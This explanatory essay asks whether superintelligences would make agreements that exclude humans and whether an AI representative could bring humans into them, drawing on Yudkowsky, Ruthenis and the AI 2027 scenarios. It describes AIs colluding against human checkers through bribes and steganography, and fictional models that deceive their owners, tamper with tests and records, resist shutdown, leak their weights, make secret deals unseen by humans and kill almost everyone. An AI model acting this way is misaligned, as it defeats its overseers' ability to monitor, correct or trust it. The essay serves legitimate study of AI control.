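# Aligned AI representatives for humanity in agreements among superintelligences

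## Why humans might be left out of agreements among superintelligences

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Some writers on AI risk argue that if several superintelligences existed at once, they would make agreements with one another, and humans would have no part in them because they lack the abilities the agreements would depend on. One proposed answer is an AI representative that negotiates and makes commitments with other AIs on behalf of humans, its principals. How much humans need a representative depends on how strong the argument for their exclusion is.

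The argument applies only if there is more than one very powerful AI. Much of the older literature expected a single winner. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay comparing the two cases, argues that the outcome depends largely on whether the leading AI can double its own capability in much less time than its closest rival needs to catch up. If it can, its lead becomes permanent. But if training a successor takes three to six months and the rival is only months behind, the leader can double its capability very few times before the rival catches up. The essay slightly favors the view that the fastest kinds of self-improvement won't happen, with a lot of uncertainty, so a world of several roughly equal AIs remains possible.

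Some people have thought that a world with multiple superintelligences could be safe for humans, because AIs that do not share human goals probably do not share each other's goals either. Humans might therefore have the AIs watch one another and reward whichever one reports a plot. The argument against this starts with a simple game.

### Prediction and the prisoner's dilemma

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

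| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0). If both defect for this reason, each gets 1, although both could have had 2 by cooperating. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when the lone defector's payoff is the highest, followed by the payoff for mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then the lone cooperator's. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a nuclear arms race as an example. Building the weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that gets them first takes 2 from its rival. Adding 2 to every payoff in that race gives the numbers in the table.

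The case for defecting depends on the other player's choice being fixed. An exact copy of you will make the same choice you do, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each. Cooperating can also be better when the link between the players is weaker. Suppose the other player predicts your choice correctly with probability *p*, and cooperates exactly when it predicts that you will. Cooperating then earns you 2*p* on average, while defecting earns *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is greater than three quarters.

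Philosophers disagree about whether *p* belongs in the calculation. On the causal view, the prediction has already been made, so your choice cannot change it and defecting still gains you 1. Under logical decision theory, which many writers in this debate favour, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in someone else's prediction of it. Verification avoids this dispute. If one player can prove before anyone moves that it will cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

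Mutual prediction means that each party can work out what the other will do, including how the other's choice depends on its own. Humans fall short at working out this dependence. Suppose a superintelligence can predict a certain human perfectly, but the human can't tell whether the AI will keep its word. The human's choice then can't respond to the AI's real intentions, so a selfish AI does best by defecting, even though the human is easy to predict. The AI gets a payoff of 3 if the human is trusting and 1 if the human is wary.

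### Yudkowsky's points 34 and 35

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligences in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI smarter than humans will kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, publishes a version revised in 2025.

Point 34 of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" concerns twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the obvious equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. His conclusion also requires that the twenty can reason reliably about each other's code and that they gain something by cooperating. The second assumption is fairly easy to grant, because different goals are seldom exactly opposed. An AI that wants paperclips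 and an AI that wants staples would each rather have half the universe than be switched off by humans while they fight each other. Finally, the conclusion requires that none of the twenty cares about humans, since otherwise humans would get something without having to bargain for it.

Even if all these premises are true, calling the conclusion "obvious" is a strong claim, because many different arrangements can be stable when players can make their choices depend on each other's code. The premises explain why humans could not hold a superintelligence to a bargain, but they give weaker support for the idea that twenty superintelligences would all settle on the same arrangement.

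Point 35 is about using one AI to check another. A designer AI draws up plans for a nanosystem, a machine built at the scale of molecules, and a second AI inspects them for the humans. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer does not need to know what the checker wants. It commits to giving half the universe to any agent that inspects its plans and lets them through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it keeps quiet, because half the universe is worth more to it than whatever the humans offer for honest work. The humans cannot make a rival offer of the same kind, because this depends on one mind verifying another's commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks no human-level intelligence can do.

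Yudkowsky adds a version for readers who distrust unusual decision theories. The designer hides the code of a new superintelligence in its plans. A superhuman checker can see from the plans that this superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker, so it no longer has to trust the designer. Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

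### How the AIs might reach agreement

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) explains how AIs with different goals could ally against humans. One way depends on the AIs reasoning alike. For any given goal and situation, some action is best, and better reasoners find it more often, so AIs that keep improving should converge on the same methods of thought wherever they started. Each can then predict what the others will decide by looking at its own decision. Suppose humans keep the AIs apart and forbid them to talk. Each AI sees that conspiring together and dividing the gains honestly would be better than being played off against the others. It also sees that if it decides to join and share, the others will too, so they all join. Cooperation like this, which rests on each party predicting the others without any communication, is called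 an acausal agreement.

Ruthenis argues that a superintelligence could not gain by pretending to cooperate and then cheating. If cheating were the better policy, all the superintelligences would have arrived at it and would know that the others had too, so there would be no cooperation to exploit. Humans are left out because they neither share the superintelligences' common methods nor know what those methods are. He compares humans to a suspect questioned alongside two others who are old friends. The friends, in separate rooms, guess the same alibi. The third suspect's story doesn't match theirs and exposes him, though nobody meant him any harm.

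AIs that reason alike may still fail to agree on the terms of a deal, because they may hold different resources and want different things, and "share fairly" does not specify a split. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates the difficulty with two people who would rather attend any concert together than go alone, one of whom prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both want to coordinate, but the game gives them no way to determine which concert to choose. Near-identical AIs could settle on an equal split, but unequal ones might not reach an agreement. That seems unlikely to help humans, who could be caught in a war between superintelligences.

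The other route is inspection of code. Ruthenis supposes that superintelligences will solve the alignment problem for themselves, meaning that each will be able to state its own values exactly and check whether another system has them. They could then build a common successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals, and give it their resources. Humans could not join such a treaty, because in this scenario they cannot tell whether a program has human values. Any of the AIs could teach them how, but that would only add another party to share the resources with. If humans tried to force an AI to reveal the method, it could give them a convincing fake.

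Ruthenis finds both routes plausible but thinks neither is necessary. His third argument, which he admits is weaker, is that powerful parties that loathe each other often combine against weak ones because they talk to each other faster and more often. Each round of talks gives the participants another chance to protect their interests, so the result comes to favor those who took part in the most rounds.

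His example is a pre-industrial tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation local knowledge and help in trapping the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible, and the nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. But they meet each other constantly and the tribe only occasionally. Between two meetings with the tribe, one nation hints at the plot to its rival to gain an advantage in another negotiation. The rival becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less valuable, and makes a counter-offer the tribe could never match. The two nations then make a deal at the tribe's expense.

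A commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that colonial powers did not unite against local peoples. They fought one another for territory, and local peoples took sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the choice of ally seems to have mattered. Ruthenis asked how often playing both sides had left the colonised better off, and the commenter did not claim that it generally had. The history is therefore evidence against the idea that rivals will unite against a weaker party, but only weak evidence that the weaker party does well when they don't.

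The same commenter made a possibly more important point, that Ruthenis assumes every AI is wholly misaligned. If some AIs were partly aligned with humans, they might ally around those shared values, as the democracies did in the Second World War, and face a rival coalition held together by convenience.

### Doubts about AI coordination

AIs with different owners may not be able to inspect each other's code. A company can examine its own model in as much detail as it likes and has good reason to keep a competitor's model out, so an AI's overseers are better placed to read it than its would-be conspirators are. Many of the ways AIs might build trust would also help the overseers. If two AIs plot by email, for example, a human can read the emails or pose as a third AI. Ruthenis replies that AIs could use steganography, hiding messages inside ordinary output where only another superintelligence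 would notice them. AIs might also reach agreement through similar reasoning, which requires no access to each other's code but more confidence that their reasoning would converge.

Having access to a neural network is also far from understanding it, because the network is a vast array of numbers produced by training, not written by anyone. Yudkowsky himself says in point 25 of his list that no one knows what goes on inside these "giant inscrutable matrices". In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of his list four years later, one commenter still maintained that we don't know what preferences current models contain and have no reliable way to choose them. For superintelligences to understand each other, they would have to be much better at this problem, or avoid it by building something new and readable, like the successor hidden in the nanosystem plans. A mature superintelligence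 could well do either, but it doesn't follow that the AIs just before it could, and humans would be relying on those earlier AIs as checkers.

It therefore matters how AIs gain the ability to coordinate, which comes in degrees and may grow slowly and unevenly across AIs. If so, people could see small conspiracies before large ones and pull back, and they might hand over most decisions while AIs were still only somewhat better than humans at coordinating. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* gave the standard reply that capability can grow steadily while danger stays near zero and then rises sharply. Likewise, in the game above, raising *p* from 0.74 to 0.76 barely changes the players but switches the better choice from defecting to cooperating.

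Humans have some control over how accurately the AIs must predict each other before conspiracy becomes their better option. Raising the reward for a lone informer from 3 to 9 raises the required accuracy from 75% to 90%, provided the informer believes it will get the reward. In general, the threshold is *T*/(1 + *T*), where *T* is the informer's payoff, so a larger reward always helps but never rules conspiracy out.

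The economist Robin Hanson, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, called it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system and so defeat the checks that competition provides. Having many checkers seems to support his view, because if each of twenty would keep a secret nine times in ten, independently of the others, all twenty would keep it only about 12% of the time. Yudkowsky and Ruthenis would reject the assumption of independence, since on their account the checkers would all stay silent for the same reason. Much of the disagreement is about how strongly the decisions of different AIs would be correlated, which nobody has measured in a superintelligence.

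*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives eight team members' views on Yudkowsky's list, and point 35 was among the items they disagreed about most. One member found it hard to imagine highly intelligent AIs playing any game that humans intended. Another would reject the point if Yudkowsky meant it to cover debate, a method in which AIs argue against each other in front of a judge.

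In a one-line published comment on point 34, the commenter marked the claim "unclear", unconvinced that it was an unusually hard case of corrigibility (an AI's allowing its principals to correct it or shut it down) "for the AI we'd use to help us". The comment assumes that humans might have a superintelligence of their own, a possibility that the twenty-superintelligence story leaves out. Every argument for excluding humans depends on their inability to read the code, reason in the shared way, or keep up with the talks. An AI could do all three, but whether it could do them for humans is an open question.

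## What it would mean for an AI to represent humanity

Political theorists have long disagreed about what it takes to act *for* somebody, and their distinctions apply fairly well to AI. Most of them start from Hanna Pitkin's account in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In the plainest sense, to represent people is to make them present somewhere they are not. Her fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* quotes, requires a representative to act in the interest of the people it represents and to respond to their wishes. It need not ask them before every step, but their wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". By that standard, an AI represents humans if it negotiates and makes commitments with other AIs in their interest, and if their wishes could change what it does. Neither an AI that obeyed every order with no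 concern for the results nor a benevolent AI that nobody could influence would meet both requirements.

Pitkin did not think a representative should simply do what its principal would do. Her example is Jones, who is bad with figures and sends someone else to a financial conference. Jones would give up in frustration and probably decide badly, and his representative has no duty to do the same. Humans who sent an AI to bargain with superintelligences would be in Jones's position. If the AI negotiated just as they would, it would have the same weakness that kept them from negotiating themselves.

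### Four roles an AI could take

An AI adviser tells humans what it thinks and leaves the negotiating to them. The AI on the other side still has to predict whether the humans will keep their promises, and a trustworthy adviser doesn't make them any more predictable. Advice can also turn into control. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of the arrival of superintelligence, describes American and Chinese diplomats meeting in June 2028 with AIs advising them through earpieces and laptops. The diplomats observe the formalities while the AIs steer both sides.

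A delegate follows instructions from its principals. They give it a mandate, the set of agreements they authorise it to make, and it refers anything else back to them. They might tell it to accept any treaty that leaves humans the Earth and a third of the reachable galaxies. This keeps humans in charge but is slow. The AI researchers in *AI 2027* work at 40 times human speed by April 2028. If a delegate's principals took a day to consider a new offer, a counterpart running at that speed would do forty days' work before they answered.

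*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues for building roughly this type of AI, because designers would not have to specify human values precisely and people could use the AI to help keep it aligned as it became more capable.

A trustee uses its own judgment about what is best for its principals. The classic defence of this role is Edmund Burke's 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. A colleague had told the voters that they should be able to give their member of Parliament binding instructions. Burke replied that a member owes them his judgment as well as his effort. He argued that lawmaking is a matter of reason, so it makes little sense to decide before the discussion, or to leave the conclusion to people three hundred miles from those who heard the arguments. His argument is stronger for AI, since humans could sit through the whole negotiation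 and still not follow it.

But Burke's argument also relied on Parliament being the assembly of one nation with one interest, not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests". A negotiation among superintelligences would be such a congress. Burke told the people of Bristol that their member should not support them when their interest plainly conflicted with the good of the whole community. By the same reasoning, a representative that saw the other AIs as part of its community would sometimes have to give up human interests for another AI's goal, such as making paperclips.

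The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld offers a way to keep the useful part of Burke's position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he separates whose good representatives aim at, whose judgment they rely on, and how much they respond to sanctions such as losing their seats. Humans could want an AI that aims only at their good, relies on its own judgment about how to achieve it, and still answers to them.

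*Superintelligence 15*, a summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), defines an oracle as an AI that answers questions, a genie as one that carries out a command and waits for another, and a sovereign as one that acts on human values without taking orders from anyone. An adviser is close to an oracle, and a delegate is close to a genie. A trustee acts on its own judgment, as a sovereign does, but its principals can still overrule or dismiss it.

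A working sovereign has the advantage that nobody could turn it to private ends. But if it were faulty, nobody could repair it, so its designers would have to get its values right before giving up control. By Pitkin's standard, it is doubtful that a sovereign represents anyone, so "guardian" seems a better word for it. It might give great weight to what humans want, but they would have no way to make it heed their objections.

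A representative can mix these roles. It might do what it thinks its principals want until they instruct it otherwise, or it might negotiate as a trustee and then submit the result for approval.

### The proposal as an argument

The proposal that an AI could bring humans into the agreement has six premises:

1. The representative is faithful. It reliably tries to get what its principals want, or would want on reflection.
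2. The other AIs can verify its policy, meaning what it will do in each situation that matters to the deal.
3. Its promises bind, so that neither it nor its principals can drop them later when that would pay.
4. It brings something that the other AIs want or fear.
5. It arrives before the others have settled matters among themselves, with enough ability to deal with them.
6. It has authority to speak for humans.

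If all six conditions hold, humans share in the agreement, though their share could be small. An AI that met every condition except faithfulness could still get a deal, but only for itself. A counterpart needs to know that the representative will keep its side of the bargain, for whatever reason, but doesn't need it to be faithful to humans.

An AI representative's faithfulness to humanity would have to come mostly from how people build and choose it. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describes two ways of getting an agent to do what you want. You can watch it and punish it when it strays, or you can pick an agent that already has reasons to do what you want and ask it to explain itself afterwards. Humans couldn't follow most of a superintelligence's moves, so they would depend heavily on the second method. That method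 fails if they choose badly, because a badly chosen agent could also give them false explanations.

Authority is easy to overlook because the other AIs might deal with a representative that no human had authorised. The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that an audience can make someone a group's spokesman just by treating them as one, which is not the same as the group authorising them. Pitkin finds a related idea in Burke, who held that Birmingham had "virtual" representation in Parliament even though it elected no members, because Bristol's members stood for the trading interest that the two cities shared. If one company's AI bargained for the whole species, most people would, like Birmingham's residents, have no say in choosing their representative. Authority also matters to the other AIs, because a deal is worth less to them if humans might refuse to recognise it while they still control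 armies, power stations and chip factories.

### Safer-4's bargain with DeepCent-2

The two fullest published cases of an AI representative are both works of fiction written as forecasts. The earlier is the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the more hopeful of its two endings. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, discovers that its best model has been hiding research findings so that it can align the next system to itself. The company shuts that model down and builds replacements that reason in readable English. The first, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it can't plot without humans noticing. Researchers read its thoughts, compare them with the goals they intended, and try new training methods until one produces an aligned model, Safer-2. Safer-2 helps oversee Safer-3, whose reasoning humans can't read directly, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4, which is superintelligent by April 2028.

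The humans in the story can't be sure that any of this has worked. The written case for Safer-4's safety seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it.

China's model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned but has persuaded its owners that it isn't. Safer-4 suspects this, and American diplomats offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. China declines. The Americans then offer tests that China can run itself. Older Chinese models run them and report that DeepCent-2 is aligned, and the Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have tampered with the tests.

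In July 2028, DeepCent-2 asks Safer-4, without its owners' knowledge, what Safer-4 will offer it. It admits that it doesn't care about China and wants to accumulate power and computing resources and work on interesting research tasks forever. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training succeeded and that it will one day help its American principals fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies, though they are not yet ambitious enough to ask for this. Safer-4 acts as a trustee here because it bargains for what it expects its principals to want later.

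Safer-4 and the United States are the stronger side, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no exact split. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth and leaves it to Safer-4. In exchange for a few percent more of the resources, it will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, to enforce the bargain. Its overriding aim is to uphold the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. The two AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries gradually replace their old chips under international monitoring. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, cheating gets harder as the replacement goes on. If one side breaks the treaty when 30% of the chips are new, it must fight that 30% of its own infrastructure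 and all of its adversary's. Hidden datacentres are risky too, because Consensus-1, running on the cheater's own new chips, would hunt them down.

The 30% example works best for two equal sides, but in the story OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power. Suppose that strength depended only on computing power, and that China had one unit and America five. If America breached the treaty when 30% of the chips were new, it would have 3.5 units against 2.5. It would lose this advantage only once 40% of the chips were new. Past 50%, no lead in computing power would be large enough to give the breaching side an advantage. This agrees with the scenario's claim that the treaty is secure once a supermajority of chips run Consensus-1, but the weaker side would need some other protection before that.

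Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could build such an enforcer today. They expect building one to be easy once someone has worked out how to align superintelligences, because a method that can align an AI to a list of principles can also align it to a treaty.

The two AIs write a decoy treaty for the public, a generous peace between America and China. The machinery that enforces the decoy also enforces the real bargain. DeepCent-2 tells its owners only about the decoy, while Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House. Both governments agree, and people in both countries celebrate. Around 2030, AI systems sabotage China's attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup follows. Countries then join a world government under obvious American control. Safer-4 answered to the White House and a small committee overseeing OpenBrain, while the Chinese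 people's only representative was DeepCent-2, which betrayed them.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, both designers of the enforcer, Consensus-1, are misaligned. They tell humans that it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish, but they give it a compromise between their own goals, and in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. Consensus-1 works as its designers intended in both endings, but humans do well only in the one where one of the designers is faithful to some of them.

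Kokotajlo and colleagues present the slowdown ending as their best guess at how humans could keep control from the same starting point, not as a recommendation. They think slowing down was better than racing, but they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. They consider the slowdown ending's technical assumptions about alignment optimistic, and it also requires luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

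### Elara-3's quarter of space

The later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes two starting conditions. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and its misaligned model, Agent-4, resists being shut down. One rival, Elaris Labs, builds an aligned model, Elara-3. The US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, because it seems more likely than not to be misaligned.

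By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allied with China's model, later named Deep-2. It also leaks its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries begin using it.

In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm strikes an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped to escalate the conflict until a takeover was possible, though they gave themselves only a 10% chance of success. When the United States does not escalate, they contact Elara-3 directly, with no human monitoring. They have conventional and biological weapons and will use them if they must, but they would rather leave Earth alone and split the rest of the universe.

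The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25%. Elara-3 will manage its share for the United States and its allies. Its side would probably have won a war, but Elara-3 accepts a smaller share because it is averse to risk and to the deaths a war would cause. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the Chinese government trusts it.

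Consensus-1 again enforces both a public treaty, this time on AI arms control, and a secret division of space. Manufacturing enough of the new chips will take nearly a year, so until then the treaty relies on measures that inspectors can check in person. The world switches off roughly 90% of its AI computing power and cuts the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, which makes it impossible to train new models on them. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared chips and hope to keep them below 5% of the total. Human inspectors do much of the verification during these months, so in this scenario humans have something to contribute even to a bargain they couldn't have negotiated. When Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, the AIs are fairly but not entirely certain that they have built the division of space into its goals.

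Elara-3 reports the entire discussion to the White House, which decides that it has no better option. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host countries about the arms treaty and leave out the rest. Only the most senior US officials know that three quarters of space will go to AIs with no interest in humans.

The scenario's author presents these events as the most likely course from its starting assumptions, but says the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war. The author followed the branch in which it holds largely because that branch was easier to model. Elaris succeeds partly because the author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project team. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, found the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He suggested that the United States might instead have kept racing and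 won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out.

Both scenarios end with a jointly designed enforcer, but that is weak evidence that real superintelligences would build one. The later scenario took the idea from *AI 2027* after two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, ran into problems.

### Which premises the scenarios assume

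| Premise | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | Assumed: the new training method works | Assumed: alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027* |
| Verifiable policy | Assumed: each AI can check the design of Consensus-1 | Assumed, with some doubt about whether the design worked |
| Binding promises | Argued for: the enforcer and its chips make cheating costly | Argued for: inspections first, then the enforcer |
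| Something to offer or fear | Argued for: America has far more computing power | Argued for: America would probably win a war |
| Time and ability | Assumed: Safer-4 is ready before China wins or war starts | Assumed: Elara-3 narrowly regains the lead in time |
| Authority | Assumed: White House approval is enough | Assumed: White House approval is enough |

Both scenarios focus mostly on how to make promises binding, and their solution depends on verification. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 write a third AI together that each can check, so neither has to read the other's mind. But each must be able to spot a trap the other has hidden in the design, and the less capable AI has more reason to worry. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explain how DeepCent-2 could rule out such a trap.

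Readers know that Safer-4 is faithful because the narrator tells them. The White House can rely only on Safer-4's own account of its talks with DeepCent-2 and a safety case written mostly by AIs. In the other ending, American officials also have a safety case and an AI they trust, but they are wrong to trust it. Together, the two endings make a good case that a faithful representative would be very valuable, but the people in the story have no way to tell whether they have one.

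Authority gets the least attention when the deal is made. Safer-4 and Elara-3 both negotiate before asking officials for approval, and the officials have little choice but to rely on the AIs' advice. American voters approve of a peace treaty without hearing how the AIs have divided space. In the later scenario, America's closest allies have votes on certain high-stakes AI decisions, but the secret stays within the US government and nobody consults the rest of the world.

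## Whether the proposal assumes the alignment problem is already solved

Safer-4 and Elara-3 could bargain for humans because the people who wrote their stories made them faithful. A critic can turn that assumption into a dilemma. If humans can build an aligned superintelligence, they hardly need a place in an agreement among misaligned ones, because they could have built aligned AIs from the start. If they can't, they have no aligned AI to represent them.

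In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis argues that people can't sign the AIs' treaty because they can't check a program's values. If so, they can't sign through a representative either, because they would first have to check the representative. Ruthenis adds that people who could do the checking would have built an aligned AI, so they would not be in this position.

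That last step assumes that checking a solution is about as hard as finding one, which is often false. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant but may need years to recover them from the product. Still, Ruthenis has a point about people who hope to bargain with a misaligned AI directly. They would have to confirm that it will treat them well because of the bargain, which is more complicated than confirming that it will treat them well with or without one.

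### When the aligned AI is not the strongest

One company may succeed at alignment while its competitors fail. Elara-3 was aligned but still gave up three quarters of space because two misaligned AIs could threaten a war. Pursuing alignment can even make a developer lose its lead. Elaris Labs fell behind partly because it kept its models' reasoning in readable text after its rivals had moved to a faster form that nobody could read.

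Yudkowsky would say that an AI in Elara-3's position has come too late. In the list MIRI publishes, he defines success as aligning an AI for some task large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI, which he offers to show how much power is needed, not as a plan. An AI that completed such a task in time would have no misaligned superintelligences to negotiate with. But he also supposes that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the aligned AI arrives third, or its owners forbid anything so drastic, it will have to fight its rivals or negotiate with them.

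A better reply is that knowledge of how to align AIs would spread. No company wants an AI that will betray it, and training is so expensive that developers tend to copy whatever has already worked. A world with one aligned superintelligence and several misaligned ones might therefore be rare or brief. But a published method would not help much with misaligned AIs that are already running and can resist retraining, as Agent-4 could. So the first half of the dilemma doesn't hold in general, though it may hold in most of the worlds where alignment succeeds early.

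### How much alignment the job requires

"Solved" can mean very different things. Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful, useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Nobody would appoint a negotiator by that standard, but a representative doesn't need a complete theory of human good either. Its mandate might be to keep the Earth and a third of the reachable galaxies for humans, and to sign nothing that settles how humans will use them, so that humans could work out the hard questions later.

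Such an AI would be corrigible, not a sovereign. Yudkowsky warns against confusing the two because they fail for different reasons. He thinks a sovereign is out of reach on a first try because human values are too complicated to teach. He considers corrigibility somewhat less hopeless, but it conflicts with the pursuit of almost any goal, since an AI that has been switched off can't achieve anything. Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself.

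A narrow mandate limits what an AI may sign but doesn't make it any less capable. An AI that can negotiate with superintelligences without being outmatched can do much else, and the mandate restrains it only if it wants to obey. It would probably know what its principals meant by "keep the Earth for humans", but the difficulty is getting it to act on that meaning when another reading would suit it better.

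Software design offers some protection for simpler jobs. A commenter on Ruthenis's post described an AI that handles one isolated request at a time, such as checking a patient's treatment plan, and then forgets it. It doesn't know who sent the request or whether anyone is watching, so it has little opportunity to conspire. A negotiator can't work this way because it has to remember earlier offers. An AI that checks single clauses of a treaty might.

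Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the difficulty of alignment lies in making death less than certain, and that only slightly more effort would then bring the risk below 5%. If he is right, an AI that is just aligned enough to negotiate is almost as hard to build as a thoroughly aligned one.

### A weaker AI that humans trust

Humans might use an AI they already trust to check a stronger candidate, or to check the treaty the candidate brings back. This checker would refuse a bribe, unlike the paperclip maximizer in Yudkowsky's point 35, but the stronger AI might fool it.

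Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a chain in which a trusted AI checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted AI for the next step. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players would expect to score about ten points for each one the weaker scores, they estimated that the chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a task about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower for stronger systems. The backdoor task is probably the closest of the four to finding a hidden trap in a treaty.

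The chain can also fail even if none of its AIs is scheming. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. An AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Its many reassuring results may also share an assumption, which would make them much weaker evidence than they seem. Most sciences eventually correct such errors because something visibly fails, but a superintelligence's first visible failure could leave humans unable to correct the error.

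These problems are smaller when the gap in ability is smaller. But a representative has to be about as capable as its counterparts, so a trusted AI far below their level would also be far below the representative's.

### A coalition of partly aligned AIs

The commenter who proposed an alliance of partly aligned AIs, based on their shared concern for humans, thought it quite unlikely that every AI would be completely misaligned. Ruthenis conceded that the argument he chose to refute was not the strongest of its kind, but maintained that many people believe it.

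The idea could work even if every AI cares more about its own project than about humans. Suppose three equally strong AIs each control a third of all resources. Each values a unit spent on human welfare at 0.3, a unit spent on its own project at 0.7, and a unit spent on the others' projects at zero. If each funds its own project, each gets a value of a third of 0.7, or about 0.23. If all three fund human welfare, each gets 0.3, so they all prefer that outcome.

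Without a binding agreement, each AI would still do better by funding its own project, whatever the others did. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma, and the AIs could escape it with the same kind of agreement that was supposed to shut humans out.

The arrangement is fragile, however. Two of the AIs could exclude the third and take half of everything each, which is worth 0.35 to them if they can do it without losing much in a fight. More seriously, "human welfare" has to mean the same thing to all three. If one AI values smiling faces, another values obedience to its company and the third values praise, they have no shared goal. If they all learned the same distorted version of human welfare from similar training, they could cooperate to promote that version instead.

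Similar training also makes a mixture of partly aligned and wholly misaligned AIs less likely. But companies adapt similar models to very different work, which might make their goals diverge. A coalition could remove the need for one fully aligned AI, but someone must still have made several AIs care, at least a little, about what humans really want.

### Help from worlds where alignment succeeded

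A stranger reply to "nobody to send" is that the aligned AI could be in another world. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes that civilisations which solve alignment should run many convincing simulations of societies about to build superintelligence. If an AI takes over in a simulation and promptly rewrites itself so that it will never harm the humans on its Earth, the civilisation gives it ten real planets.

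An AI that has just taken over the real world might be unable to tell whether it is in such a simulation. By sparing the humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. An AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible should therefore spare them if it thinks the chance that it is in one of these simulations is above one in eleven.

Matolcsi is answering Nate Soares, who doubts that there are enough successful worlds to provide the resources. Soares argues that if humanity is 75 lucky coin flips away from success, everything the successful worlds own would hardly be enough to secure a single star for the failed ones. Matolcsi replies that the odds could be counted from 200 years ago instead of from today. Even if he is right, the proposal still depends on somebody somewhere having solved alignment and being willing to give up resources, and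 the humans in the failed world get only one planet out of everything they might have reached. They also have no way to instruct their benefactor, so by Pitkin's standard the benefactor would hardly represent them.

### Buying a solution from a counterpart

Ruthenis doubts that any superintelligence would teach humans how to solve alignment. But one that was losing out to the others might offer a solution in exchange for the chips and power stations that humans still controlled. Humans would then have to check that the solution worked.

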